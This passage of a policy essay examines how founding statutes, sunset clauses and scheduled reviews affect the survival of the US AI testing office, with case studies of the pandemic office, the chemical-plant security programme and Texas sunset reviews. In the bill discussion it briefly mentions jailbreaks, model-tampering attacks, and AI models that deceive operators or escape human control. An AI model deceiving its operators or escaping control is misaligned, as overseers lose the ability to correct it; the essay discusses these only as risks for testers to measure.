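Lewis studied organizations, so this isn't a flaw in his research, but it means that closure rates can badly understate the danger to an office's work. Suppose governments close 3.9% of offices a year, the average in his data, and each office also has a separate 3.9% yearly chance of being hollowed out. The second rate is invented, because nobody has measured how often hollowing out happens. After ten years, about 67% of the offices would still be open, but only about 45% would be open and still doing their original work.

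### Two readings of the wider mission

Adding innovation and standards to the mission may have saved the office. MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, described the 2025 change as a continuation of the institute's core mission under a new name, and credited support from both parties. The administration had repealed the order that led to the institute but kept the institute itself, and later asked Congress to give it more money. It might have been much less willing to do this for a body whose only stated purpose was safety, the word it had just removed from the name.

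The other reading is that the wider mission let other goals displace the safety work. Oduro's 2025 criticism supports this reading, as does the fact that the only model assessment known to have been published after the halt was about a Chinese competitor.

The first reading fits 2025 fairly well, though nobody can know whether the administration would have closed a narrower office. The second fits 2026 less well than one might expect. If other tasks had crowded out safety inside the office, as in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, testers would have been spending their time on standards or trade policy, and no evidence of that has come out. The main losses came from outside, from a feud with one company and from security officials who wanted more control over testing. OpenAI, part of the industry the office was supposed to serve, was among those who defended it.

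The mandate may have contributed indirectly. Lutnick's list focused on cybersecurity and weapons, where CAISI's work overlapped with that of the NSA and the national cyber director. Once models could carry out serious cyberattacks, both had good reason to want control of the tests. An office that studied bias or reliability would not have had such powerful rivals, but it would probably have had little support from this administration.

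### Signs of hollowing out

People outside government can watch for several signs that an office is losing its safety function. No single sign is reliable, so the table also gives one way each can mislead.

| Sign | The US office in late 2026 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Vacancies at the top | No permanent director since July at the latest | An acting head may run the office well |
| Published reports | Assessments halted in June, with one on a Chinese model in July; guidance continues | A simple count can hide which subjects have disappeared |
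| Staff numbers | Some departures, but little public information | New recruits can restore the number without the experience |
| Reporting line | Senior officials to answer to the White House | Informal arrangements don't appear on organization charts |
| Access to models | Long-standing relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic; the announcement about three other companies is gone from the website | An agreement doesn't show how early or how fully testers see a model |

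Access is the sign that outsiders can best check without the office's help. Developers publish safety documents with their new models, and these often credit the bodies that found weaknesses. In 2026, outsiders could see from this that the British institute got credit for finding flaws and CAISI got none. CAISI may still have found some, since the company could have left its findings out or the office could have asked for secrecy.

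The number of reports an office publishes is easier to judge against a target set in advance. NIST's budget request for 2027, for example, gives a target of four a year, or eight with more money. If the office published only one or two in 2027, anyone with a copy of the request could see the shortfall.

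## What a founding statute protects

The executive branch could rename the US office, remove its director and halt its reports because no statute describes the office or its duties. Two bills in Congress would write the office into law. Lewis's figures suggest that this would roughly halve the risk of closure, but so far the office has been weakened without being closed.

### What changes when a law creates an office

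In the United States, abolishing an office created by law requires majorities in the House and the Senate and a president willing to sign the repeal. Most bills also need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to reach a final vote, so a large minority of senators can usually save the office. The protection is weaker in Britain, but a repeal would still take time, and ministers would have to defend it in public.

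Congress can also close a body by ending its funding, without repealing the law that created it. The 1972 law that created the Office of Technology Assessment is still in force, three decades after Congress stopped funding the office.

A statute gives the committee that wrote it a reason to look after the office, because that committee normally oversees the office, receives its reports and can call its director to a hearing. Committees guard this kind of authority. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that some incoming House committee leaders lobbied against a special panel on AI because it would take business away from them.

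A law can also turn a task into a duty by saying that officials "shall" do it, rather than that they "may." South Korea's AI law, as first published, used the permissive form for its safety institute.

Courts enforce only some of the duties a statute creates. In 2004 the US Supreme Court ruled that people can sue an agency over inaction only if the law requires it to take a specific, separate action. A duty to appoint a director by a certain date would qualify, but a duty to measure the risks of AI probably wouldn't, because officials could claim that almost any study fulfilled it. Whoever sues must also show that the agency's failure harmed them. The coal miner who won back the black lung programme could show this, but few people could show that they were harmed by a failure to test an AI model.

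A legal duty can be useful even if no court enforces it. When members of Congress asked in August 2026 why CAISI's reports had stopped, no law required the office to publish any. If one had, the members would have been asking about a breach of the law, and the administration would have found their questions harder to ignore.

### The House and Senate bills

The House bill is Obernolte's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (H.R. 9363, 2026). The Senate bill is the *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (S. 3952), which two Republicans and two Democrats introduced in February. The table uses the June 16 draft of the House bill and the introduced version of the Senate bill.

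| | House bill | Senate bill |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the office | Center for AI Security and Innovation | Center for Artificial Intelligence Standards and Innovation |
| Host | NIST | NIST |
| Purpose | Measure AI risks, help others share information about them, keep the US ahead in AI | Help companies and agencies develop voluntary best practices for assessing AI |
| Testing | Must evaluate frontier systems from the US and from foreign adversaries | Assesses systems using public or volunteered information |
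| Must publish | Standards, guidelines and best practices | Security tools, methods and guidelines |
| May publish | Evaluations, but a company's information only with its consent | Combined information that doesn't identify its source |
| Head of the office | Appointed by the commerce secretary, with no fixed term | Method of appointment not stated |
| New power over companies | None | None |

The House bill makes testing much more central. It would require the director to set up a process for voluntary agreements with developers, under which the office could test for risks involving cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. The director would also have to evaluate defences against a list of attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and attempts to tamper with a model.

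The Senate bill lists 17 functions. Some are close to what the office does now, such as supporting red teaming and examining safeguards against the use of AI for weapons. Others are far from its current work, such as listing occupations that need AI training and examining how AI could help the government fight fraud. An office with $10 million could carry out most of these functions and have little money left for testing models.

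The word "safety" does not appear in the House draft or in the section of the Senate bill that creates the centre. An earlier House bill would have set up a similar centre to evaluate the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems, according to the House Science Committee's page *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024). The new Senate bill's sponsors said in a statement, reposted by Capitol Releases, that the bill reflects the Commerce Department's "pro-innovation rebranding" of the office.

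The absence of the word "safety" may matter less than it seems, since CAISI kept testing models after the word was dropped from its name. "Security" clearly covers a criminal who misuses a model, but less clearly covers a model that deceives its operators with no attacker involved. The House bill's general duty to measure "risks related to artificial intelligence systems" is broad enough to include such a model, but the Senate bill has no equivalent.

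In June the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 to approve a revised version of H.R. 9363, describing the revisions as conforming and technical changes. Members added work on standards for AI agents and on explaining how models reach their answers. They also told the office to track AI systems that do AI research on their own, which is the closest the bill comes to naming loss of control. The sponsor of a proposal for child safety assessments withdrew it.

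Neither bill would have prevented the halt in publication. Under the House bill, the director "may" release an evaluation. That at least gives the choice to the director rather than a White House adviser, but the commerce secretary could replace a director who published too much.

Under the Senate bill, only the company and the centre could see material that the company had given voluntarily and considered confidential. This would protect companies from leaks and might make them more willing to share unreleased models. But it might also stop the centre from passing detailed findings to the security agencies that need them.

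One clause of the House bill fits the events of summer 2026 almost exactly, though it was drafted before most of them. The clause would give the office's director a place in any discussion of AI policy that the White House convened between agencies. The director could also send recommendations straight to the National Security Council, the president's staff for security policy. The president's advisers could still ignore the director, but they could not lawfully leave the office out of those discussions.

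The Senate bill's distinctive feature is a consortium of companies, universities, federal laboratories and civil society groups, which NIST's director would have to consult at least once every three months. The consortium's members could become the organized supporters that AI safety offices lack, though they would probably defend the work on standards first.

### Where the bills stood in December 2026

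Neither bill had become law by early December. The House had not voted on any of the committee's AI bills by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow" and hoped to combine the bills into one for a vote in December. In late November, the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that he still wanted to pass the legislation before the new Congress met on January 3 (*Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ*, 2026). The Senate bill had not left committee in September, when the bill tracker PolicyRisk listed it as "Introduced" (*Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026*). However, a committee had approved a 2024 version by voice vote, according to MeriTalk.

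The bill's problem seems to be its link to more controversial legislation, rather than opposition to the office. MeriTalk reported that Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress early in the year that putting CAISI into law was an important part of the administration's AI agenda, though he wanted the office to concentrate on standards. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had also put the measure into a broader, far more controversial draft that would override many state AI laws. If the House votes on a combined bill, members who like the office but oppose overriding state laws may have to vote against it.

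Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would instead create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and let the commerce secretary restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). An office backed by those powers would depend less on companies' goodwill. But Lau and colleagues report that Trahan was rewriting the bill in November and might go ahead without Obernolte.

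The defence bill is another possible route. Congress passes one every year, so members try to attach other proposals to it. The 2020 AI law that H.R. 9363 would amend passed this way. At the start of December, Congress had not settled the final text of the 2027 defence bill. Among AI measures, controls on chip exports had the most support for inclusion, and the bills on the AI office had no confirmed place.

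The National Security Agency's AI Security Center, a possible rival to CAISSI, may get a statute sooner. ExecutiveGov reported that the House intelligence committee has approved a bill that would put the centre into law and expand it. If that were the only bill to pass, the centre would have legal duties in a field where CAISSI still worked at the president's discretion. That could strengthen the NSA's position in any dispute over who tests models for cyber risks.

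### The White House pandemic office

The White House's pandemic staff have worked both with and without a statute, so their history is a useful test of what a statute adds.

After the West African Ebola outbreak that began in 2014, the Obama administration set up a team for global health security and biodefence in the National Security Council. No law required it. In May 2018 John Bolton, President Trump's national security adviser, merged the team into a larger one that also dealt with weapons proliferation, and Timothy Ziemer, who had led the original team, left.

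People who worked there disagree about the merger's effect. Beth Cameron, who had led the original team, argued in March 2020 that closing it had left the country less prepared for COVID-19. Tim Morrison, who led the merged team, replied that combining experts on related threats had made the staff stronger. The same people and much of the same work continued for a while, so the change began as a reorganization, and it is unclear whether it later hollowed out the work. President Biden restored the separate team when he took office in 2021 and brought Cameron back to run it.

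In December 2022 Congress went further and passed a law creating an Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy. The office was part of the Executive Office of the President, and the president would appoint its director. It opened in the summer of 2023 under Paul Friedrichs, a doctor and retired Air Force general.

After Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, his administration let the office's staff dwindle to almost nobody. It chose Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert, to lead its work on pandemics, but he worked in the National Security Council, which had also housed the team without a statute. He resigned that July. The office still existed legally because Congress had not repealed the law.

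The statute prevented a formal abolition but did very little else. The pandemic staff arguably did better in 2018, when they had no legal protection but many kept working in the merged team. Because of the law, a later president could refill the office without asking Congress to create it again. This helps, but experienced staff find other jobs and a pandemic could arrive while it is empty.

The case probably makes statutes look weaker than they usually are. The office was part of the president's own staff, where presidents have the most freedom to choose their advisers. An AI testing centre inside NIST would be harder to empty in a few months because it would have career scientists, laboratories and a host agency with its own budget. But H.R. 9363 has much the same gap as the pandemic law. It gives the commerce secretary three months to appoint the first director and sets no deadline for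 replacing one who leaves. The head of NIST could keep running the centre in addition to their main job.

### The Space Development Agency

A legislature can also reverse its own decisions. The Space Development Agency, created in 2019, buys satellites for the US military. Congress gave it and a sister office, the Space Rapid Capabilities Office, semi-independent status and special powers to buy equipment, according to MeriTalk's *House Armed Services Committee Advances $1.15T Defense Bill After Marathon Markup*.

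On July 22, 2026, the House voted 219 to 206 for a defence bill that would abolish both offices. The bill covered $1.15 trillion of spending, and the offices have only a few hundred staff, so the vote is weak evidence of how many members wanted to close them. A member who wanted to save them on the floor would have had to vote against the whole bill. Repealing a statute can therefore be easier than one would expect from the rules, if the repeal is in a bill that Congress feels it has to pass.

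The agency has not closed yet. MeriTalk reported that the Senate had failed to start debate on its own version that month because Democrats objected to the bill's cost and to military action involving Iran. The two chambers still have to agree on a final text.

If the agency is abolished, its work should continue. A Space Force general quoted in Defense Daily's *SDA, RCO Missions Staying Within Portfolio Acquisition Executives, Space Force Official Says* said that the missions and people would move to the service's nine new purchasing offices. The agency might lose its freedom to make quick decisions for itself. Vincent (2026), in *SDA hopes to keep certain decision-making authorities as Congress weighs its future*, reported in September that it hoped to keep some of that freedom. Defense Daily's *Proposed Elimination of SDA And Space RCO Faces Opposition* reported that staff were unsure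 what would happen to their jobs. Some may leave before they find out.

### Choices in drafting

How much a statute protects depends on its wording. Five clauses would address most of what has gone wrong at the US office, but each would remove some flexibility, and officials could get around all of them.

**Named safety duties.** If a law had required the office to test frontier models for dangers such as the ability to help make biological weapons and the tendency to escape human control, the commerce secretary could not have rewritten its mission by announcement. An unwilling administration could still do only one quick test a year. Under H.R. 9363 it could also narrow the duty, because the centre itself would define which systems count as "frontier", and a high enough threshold would exclude most of them.

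Lists of duties also go out of date. The House draft names "model serialization attacks", which hide malicious code in the file that stores a model. These attacks are a sensible worry in 2026 but may not be in 2036. A broad duty to find and measure serious risks, followed by examples, would stay relevant longer than a list alone, but it would be vaguer and so harder for a court to enforce.

If the law requires **a separate unit**, NIST can't quietly spread the testers across its other teams. A minimum number of staff would strengthen the clause, since the pandemic office shows that a separate unit can exist without staff. The House draft sets no minimum, but it allows at most 15 experts to be hired under special rules that permit much higher pay. Obernolte proposed removing this cap but then withdrew the proposal.

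Teams that work separately stop sharing what they know, as Carrigan found in other agencies. A legal minimum could also force the centre to keep people it no longer needs when tests become automated.

**A duty to publish** would address the halt of June 2026 more directly than any other clause. The law could require a public summary of each evaluation within, for example, 60 days of a model's release, and a full version for the office's oversight committees. Officials could still avoid disclosure by classifying the findings, writing summaries too vague to be useful, or testing fewer models.

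Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing a way around a model's safeguards before the developer has fixed it helps attackers, and a company that expected a bad report could refuse the next test. A duty to publish would work best if companies also had a duty to take part in testing, which neither bill imposes.

**A fixed term for the director.** Collin Burns was dismissed after four days. A fixed term of, for example, five years would make a dismissal like his more awkward, and Lewis found that agencies whose leaders had fixed terms lasted somewhat longer. But a term alone doesn't stop a president from firing someone. In 2017, Trump fired FBI director James Comey less than four years into a ten-year term. The law would also have to limit the grounds for removal, and the Supreme Court has struck down some of these limits since 2020. An administration could avoid both protections by leaving the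 job to an acting director.

Long terms may also be a poor fit for this office, because a director who understands the models of 2026 may be out of date by 2031. A new administration that had to keep a director it distrusted might stop asking for the office's advice. Limiting how long an acting director can serve would have fewer drawbacks and would address the office's current vacancy.

An office can easily lose tasks when it moves to another department. A founding statute could require whichever body takes over the office to take over its duties, staff and unspent money as well. The EU's AI Act has much the same effect for the AI Office's tasks. Neither American bill has such a clause, although the House draft lets the commerce secretary study whether the centre should become a separate agency within the department.

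The rule would make it harder to drop work that had become pointless, or to divide the office's tasks between two bodies that could do them better. It also wouldn't cover changes that aren't formally transfers, such as the plan to have three senior officials report to the White House. To cover such changes, the law would have to specify whom the director reports to, and presidents of either party would probably resist being told how to organize their advisers.

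## Sunset clauses and scheduled reviews

Under a sunset clause in its founding statute, an office or one of its powers expires on a set date unless the legislature votes to renew it. A review clause only requires someone to evaluate the office by a certain date. Legislators use both to stop agencies from running for decades unexamined. But a sunset clause also means that people who want safety work to continue have to win a renewal vote every few years.

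### What happens if nobody acts

Legislatures leave most laws alone most of the time, so what happens when they do nothing matters a lot. That outcome depends on what the sunset or review date applies to.

| What has the date | Example | If the legislature does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| The body | Texas state agencies | The body closes |
| A power | Federal security rules for chemical plants | The body stays open but can't use the power |
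| An authorisation of funding | A bill that authorises a yearly sum for a few years | The body carries on if appropriations still arrive |
| A review | The EU's AI Office | The body and its powers carry on |

An expiry date shifts the burden of passing legislation from an office's opponents to its supporters. Because of the US Senate's 60-vote threshold, 41 senators can usually block a bill to repeal an office's statute, but they can also block a bill to renew it. An office with 59 supporters in the Senate is therefore safe from repeal but could still close if its statute has an expiry date.

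When time is short, a single senator may be able to block a bill. The Senate passes many uncontroversial bills quickly by unanimous consent, which any senator can refuse.

An office can be hollowed out if one of its powers expires but the office itself does not. An AI office could lose the right to demand access to models but keep its name, staff and budget, and so still appear intact to outsiders.

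The end of a funding authorisation usually does the least harm. Congress often appropriates money for programmes whose authorisation has run out, and it funded the US AI office for three years without ever passing a funding authorisation for it. A lapse still gives opponents an argument for spending less.

A review leaves the burden with the opponents, who have to use its findings to win a vote or persuade a minister. Those findings may help or hurt their case.

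### The American states

Most of the evidence on sunset clauses comes from US states. *Federal Sunset Proposals* (McMurtry, 2002) traces the modern version to the Colorado chapter of Common Cause, a campaign group frustrated by its attempts to reform the state's regulators. Colorado passed the first sunset law in 1976. *Termination, Innovation and the American States* (Daniels) lists 19 states that adopted one in 1977, and 36 in total by the end of 1981.

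The laws did close agencies at first. According to figures Daniels collected, states had ended 271 boards and agencies by 1982 and 325 by January 1989, so only 54 of the closures came in the later period, which was about as long as the earlier one. The first reviews probably removed the easiest targets. Archbridge Institute's *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, which summarizes a 2025 study by Jones and Quandt, likewise says that early reviews cleared a backlog, then agencies learned how to survive reviews and the process became routine.

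Closing agencies didn't necessarily shrink the government. Florida ended 90 agencies under its law and created 104 new ones.

By 1990, 12 of the 36 states had stopped using the process. McMurtry cites reasons including the cost and time of the reviews, heavy lobbying, and disappointment that so few agencies closed. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, two years after adopting it, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*.

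Daniels reports that sunset laws appealed most to weak legislatures, which needed help to supervise the executive. But part-time legislators with few staff struggled to do the reviews, and every state that dropped the process, except Illinois, had a weak legislature.

*Sunset Legislation in the States* (Baugus and Bose, 2015) compiles the results of 505 reviews in 11 states, mostly from 2005 to 2014. The reviews ended 104 boards or laws, or 21%. Ohio accounts for 79 of the 104 because it reviews many small boards and temporary committees. Without Ohio, the rate falls to about 11%. Alaska, Arizona, Connecticut and Delaware closed nothing in 48 reviews.

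In some of those closures, the agency's work also continued under another body. After a 2002 review, Maryland ended its State Board of Electrologists, which regulated permanent hair removal, because there were too few practitioners to support a separate board. The state gave the work to a new committee under its nursing board.

Congress nearly adopted a general sunset law too. Joe Biden, then a senator, introduced the first federal sunset bill in 1975. In 1978 the Senate voted 87 to 1 for a different bill that would have made Congress review most federal programmes at least once every ten years, but that bill failed in the House. Federal expiry dates therefore appear in individual laws, with no common procedure for reviewing what is about to expire.

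### How Texas does it

Texas has one of the best-established procedures. A state agency there closes on a date fixed in law unless the legislature passes a bill to continue it, usually for another 12 years. The review works as follows, according to Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *What does “Sunset” mean?*:

1. The agency writes an evaluation of itself.
2. The commission's staff, about 30 people, spend three to eight months studying the agency and interviewing its staff, its critics and the groups it affects.
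3. They publish recommendations, and the commission holds a public hearing.
4. The commission, which consists of ten legislators and two members of the public, votes on each recommendation.
5. The legislature debates a bill based on those decisions. If no bill passes, the agency has a year to wind up, with its full powers until the end.

Texas Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* gives the totals since 1977. In 603 reviews of agencies and programmes, the state abolished 42 outright and abolished another 54 while moving or merging their functions. So roughly 16% of reviews ended a body, but only 7% ended a body without passing on any of its work. (Some agencies went through several reviews, so these are rates per review and not per agency.)

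The studies of federal agencies left open how often an agency's work survives when the agency closes. In Texas, at least part of it survived in 54 of 96 cases, or 56%. The count doesn't show how much survived or how well the new hosts did the work.

The Texas Lottery Commission is a recent example. The Sunset Advisory Commission found that the agency had been passive and had no clear vision for its future. In 2025 the legislature let the agency expire and moved the lottery to the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation.

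Most reviews change an agency rather than close it. Since 2001, the legislature has enacted 80% of the commission's recommendations. The commission estimates that it has returned $17 for every dollar spent on it, though it has an interest in reporting a high figure. Baugus and Bose cite a comparison across states that found no significant difference in spending between those with sunset laws and those without.

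The procedure depends on the legislature passing bills on time, which it sometimes fails to do. According to the Texas Comptroller, the bill to continue the Texas Department of Transportation failed in 2009, and legislators had to hold a short special session to save the department. The bill failed even though nobody seriously wanted to abolish the department. Critics at the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative think tank, object that because these bills have to pass, interest groups use them to expand government.

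### The chemical-plant programme

After the September 11 attacks, the United States began to regulate security at plants that hold dangerous chemicals. The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards programme required high-risk sites to follow security plans, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency inspected the sites. The programme's legal authority had an end date, which Congress had extended four times, according to a 2023 Senate speech published by Vote Smart.

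In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the programme for two more years. Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, then blocked quick passage in the Senate, which left for recess. The authority expired on July 28. Axios' *Chemical industry scrambles amid lapse of anti-terrorism program* (2023) reported that Congress would probably renew it by September, but more than three years later Congress has not renewed it.

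In HSToday's *CFATS Expiration*, the agency described the work it had lost. It had been inspecting about 160 sites a month, finding security gaps in more than a third of them, and checking about 300 names a day against the government's terrorist watchlist. Four months after the lapse, it estimated that about 41,000 people had gained access to dangerous chemicals without that check. The agency wanted its programme back, and its figures count checks rather than prevented attacks, but a large amount of safety work did stop.

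The agency's broad mandate, which covers computer networks and many kinds of infrastructure, didn't save this part of its work. The agency stayed open and still offers plants voluntary help, so a researcher who counted only closed organizations would miss this loss.

Paul objected to the programme itself, saying it burdened businesses and duplicated other rules. The Congressional Research Service's *The CFATS Sunset and Its Implications for Chemical Security* (2023) shows that he had some support for this. In 2021 Congress's audit office compared the programme with eight others and found that six had requirements that overlapped with it for some plants. But the audit also found possible gaps, because the law exempted certain sites.

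Paul also offered to let the extension pass in return for an amendment against duplicative federal programmes in general. The programme therefore expired because of one senator's judgment and a failed bargain. Congress never decided to end it, and the only chamber that voted on it voted to keep it.

Mark Green, the chairman of the House homeland security committee, had asked the audit office, GAO, to study what would happen if the programme ended. "I guess we'll find out this way," he told Bloomberg Government (*Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse*). In September 2026 GAO published a report on chemical security since the lapse, including the effects of losing federal vetting. A review before the deadline would have been far more useful.

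Paul predicted that "nobody will notice" the lapse, and it is hard to show that he was wrong. In November 2026 a bomb at an ethanol plant in Peoria, Illinois, forced about 5,000 people to leave the area. Chemical Processing's *BioUrja Employee Indicted After Bomb Found at Illinois Plant* (2026) connects the incident with concerns about the lapsed programme. But nobody has shown that the programme would have covered this plant or stopped the man prosecutors have charged, whom news reports identify as an employee.

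The Senate's long inaction since 2023 suggests that support for the programme was weak. Senate leaders could have overcome one opponent by spending several days on the bill, but they apparently had other priorities, as one would expect from Olson's argument about thinly spread interests. Under a permanent law, that weak support would have been enough to keep the inspectors at work.

### The information-sharing law

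The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats with each other or the government. Several government programmes depend on it. Congress set the law to expire after ten years so that lawmakers could revise it later.

By autumn 2025 legislators were making progress on a replacement, according to Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026). Then a dispute over the budget shut down much of the government on October 1, and the law lapsed the same day. Since then it has survived on short extensions:

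- The deal that reopened the government in November 2025 extended the law to the end of January 2026.
- It lapsed again for a few days. A spending law signed on February 3 extended it to September 30 and covered the earlier gap retroactively, according to Brown (2026), in *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*.
- The stopgap law that the president signed on September 2 extended it to December 11, 2026.

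In early December, the law was still due to expire on December 11. A longer extension had wide support. A House committee voted unanimously for one in 2025, and the House's defence bill would extend the law to 2035. Thirty-five business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026). But the Senate hadn't started debating its own defence bill, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) describes the bill's future as uncertain.

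The main obstacle in the Senate is again Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible for the law. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that he would support a long extension if it included his amendment to stop the government from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. The amendment has little to do with whether companies should share warnings about hackers, though its aim may be worthwhile. Neither the shutdown nor the amendment reflects a judgment that the law has failed.

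The damage so far seems modest. Michael Daniel, who runs an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" among those already sharing. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged new organizations from starting to share, and that the fight had distracted people from other cybersecurity problems.

A long lapse could affect AI policy more directly. According to industry groups quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the administration says its Gold Eagle programme on software vulnerabilities depends on the law's protections.

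Congress has repeatedly renewed the information-sharing law but not the chemical programme. Industry support alone doesn't explain the difference, since chemical companies wanted their programme back too. One likely reason is that legislators put the information-sharing law into spending bills that had to pass, though this also made its renewal depend on disputes over the whole federal budget.

### What renewals cost

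To illustrate how much an expiry date could matter, consider a hypothetical office with a 5% chance of closure every year. Its chance of lasting 20 years is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%.

If the office also needs a renewal every five years, and each has a 90% chance of passing, the chance that all four pass is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The office's chance of lasting 20 years then falls from 36% to about 24% (0.36 × 0.66).

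The general formula is

chance of survival = (1 − h)ᵀ × pⁿ

where h is the yearly hazard from everything except a failed renewal, T is the number of years, n is the number of renewals and p is the chance of passing each one. It assumes that each renewal has the same chance, whatever happened before.

| Arrangement | Yearly hazard | Chance of lasting 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| No expiry date | 5% | 36% |
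| One renewal, 90% likely | 5% | 32% |
| Four renewals, each 90% likely | 5% | 24% |
| Twenty renewals, each 98% likely | 5% | 24% |
| Four renewals, each 90% likely | 3% | 36% |

Frequent renewal votes can do a lot of harm even when each one is likely to pass. Twenty yearly votes with a 98% chance of success lower the chance of survival about as much as four votes with a 90% chance. This is a reason to worry about laws that depend on repeated short extensions.

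Renewals might lower the hazard between votes if they improve the office or win it new supporters. The last row shows that, with four renewals, the hazard would have to fall from 5% to about 3% a year to offset the risk added by the votes themselves.

A sunset clause or scheduled review could help an office survive. Opponents might wait for the expiry date instead of trying to close the office in ordinary years, and a review might fix a problem before it became a scandal. But there is little sign of this effect in the federal evidence. Kuipers and colleagues found a higher risk of closure for agencies with a sunset clause, while Boin and colleagues found no significant difference. Lewis's estimate for temporary agencies, nearly four times the usual hazard, is a poor guide because Congress meant many of them to end.

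A guess of 90% for each renewal is somewhat higher than past rates. Baugus and Bose's figure without Ohio implies that about 89% of reviewed boards and laws continued, and in Texas about 84% did. The chemical programme was renewed four times but not the fifth. However, the averages mix obscure licensing boards with important agencies, and an AI office's chances would depend heavily on who controlled the legislature that year.

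If a legislature would never create an office without a sunset clause, accepting the clause raises the office's chance of lasting 20 years from zero to 24%. Now suppose a permanent bill has a 40% chance of passing and a temporary one has a 70% chance. The chance that the office is created and lasts 20 years is then about 14% with the permanent bill and 16% with the temporary one. With these renewal odds, the clause is worth accepting if it makes the bill more than about 1.5 times as likely to pass.

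The US AI office is in a different position because it already exists without a statute. Suppose its risk of closure is 5% a year and a statute would roughly halve that to 2.4%, in line with Lewis's estimate. A statute that had to be renewed four times, with each renewal uncertain, would then give the office about a 40% chance of lasting 20 years, compared with 36% without a statute and about 61% with a permanent one.

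Much would also depend on what expired. If only the statute's special duties lapsed, NIST could go back to running the office under its general powers, as it has since 2023. If the law ended the office itself on that date, NIST would probably have to close it.

Twenty years may also be too long a period to consider. If the first renewal vote is five years away, a sunset clause adds no risk of a failed vote before then, and those five years could matter more for AI than the following fifteen. But staff and companies may start to leave well before a doubtful renewal.

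### Reviews without an expiry date

The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to evaluate the EU's AI Office by August 2, 2028. The Commission must consider whether the office has enough powers for its tasks and whether it needs stronger powers and more resources, then report to the European Parliament and the member states. These questions lean towards strengthening the office, and a poor evaluation would not automatically close it.

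The main weakness is that the Commission will be judging part of itself. It might not want to admit that it gave the office too few engineers or let promoting AI take priority over enforcement. The Parliament could ask for better answers, but it couldn't use an approaching expiry date to get them.

From 2011, British government departments had to review, every three years, many of the public bodies that work at arm's length from ministers. Ministers replaced these reviews with "tailored" ones in 2016, and replaced those with another programme in 2022. None of these schemes closed a body automatically, but a review could lead to closure, as one had earlier for the Apple and Pear Research Council. The AI Security Institute is a unit inside a department, so reviews of arm's-length bodies don't normally cover it. The government set it a looser test in 2023, when it promised funding on the condition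 that the institute show it still needed the money.

Audit offices have the advantage of independence. The US office works for Congress, and members can ask it to examine a problem at any time, as Democrats did over the merger of the offshore drilling agencies. It can recommend changes but can't order them. Auditors also can't control how people use their findings. Paul quoted the 2021 chemical audit as a reason to end the programme, but a supporter could have cited it as a reason to fix the overlaps and close the gaps.

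Deadlines without an automatic consequence are easy to miss. A 2022 law gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency until October 4, 2025, to publish its final rules on reporting cyber incidents. The agency sent them to the White House for approval about a year late, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *CISA Sends CIRCIA Reporting Final Rule to OMB* (2026). Nobody lost powers or funding when the date passed, and companies waited longer for the rules. A late review of an AI office would do little harm if the office were working well, but it would help officials who had hollowed it out.

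The two American bills on the AI office set deadlines of this kind for appointing the first director and for consulting the new consortium. Missing either might lead to an awkward hearing or perhaps a lawsuit, but it wouldn't close the office.

The broader House draft on AI has a more important date, the end of its proposed three-year override of state AI laws (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). If Congress passed the draft, companies would want the override renewed, and legislators would have to return to AI policy about three years later. Supporters of the AI office could then ask for more powers or money, and its opponents could ask for cuts in exchange for their votes.

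Any review of a broad agency can overlook its safety work. A reviewer who gave NIST one overall grade might praise its atomic clocks and its help for manufacturers without noticing that its AI testers had stopped publishing. Reviewers also tend to count what they can measure, and safety is hard to measure, so it is at a disadvantage here as it is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model.

When Texas moved its lottery into the much broader licensing department, it also scheduled a separate review of the lottery for 2028–29. A legislature could likewise require a separate review of AI testing, whichever body was doing it by then. The reviewers would need access to unpublished results and should hear from testers without their managers present. They could also ask outside experts to repeat a sample of the tests.

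Reviews also take time. Baugus and Bose estimate that completing one and acting on it can take several hundred to several thousand hours. If the office's testers spent 2,000 hours on a review, the office would lose about a year of one tester's work.

### The case against permanent agencies

Supporters of expiry dates have a serious argument that ordinary politics doesn't reliably remove bad agencies. In an article from about 2002, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noted that around 10% of American business establishments close each year and complained that agencies could enjoy "immortality without good performance". Agencies do close, at a rate of about 3.9% a year in Lewis's study, but James and colleagues found that British agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to close than those that met them.

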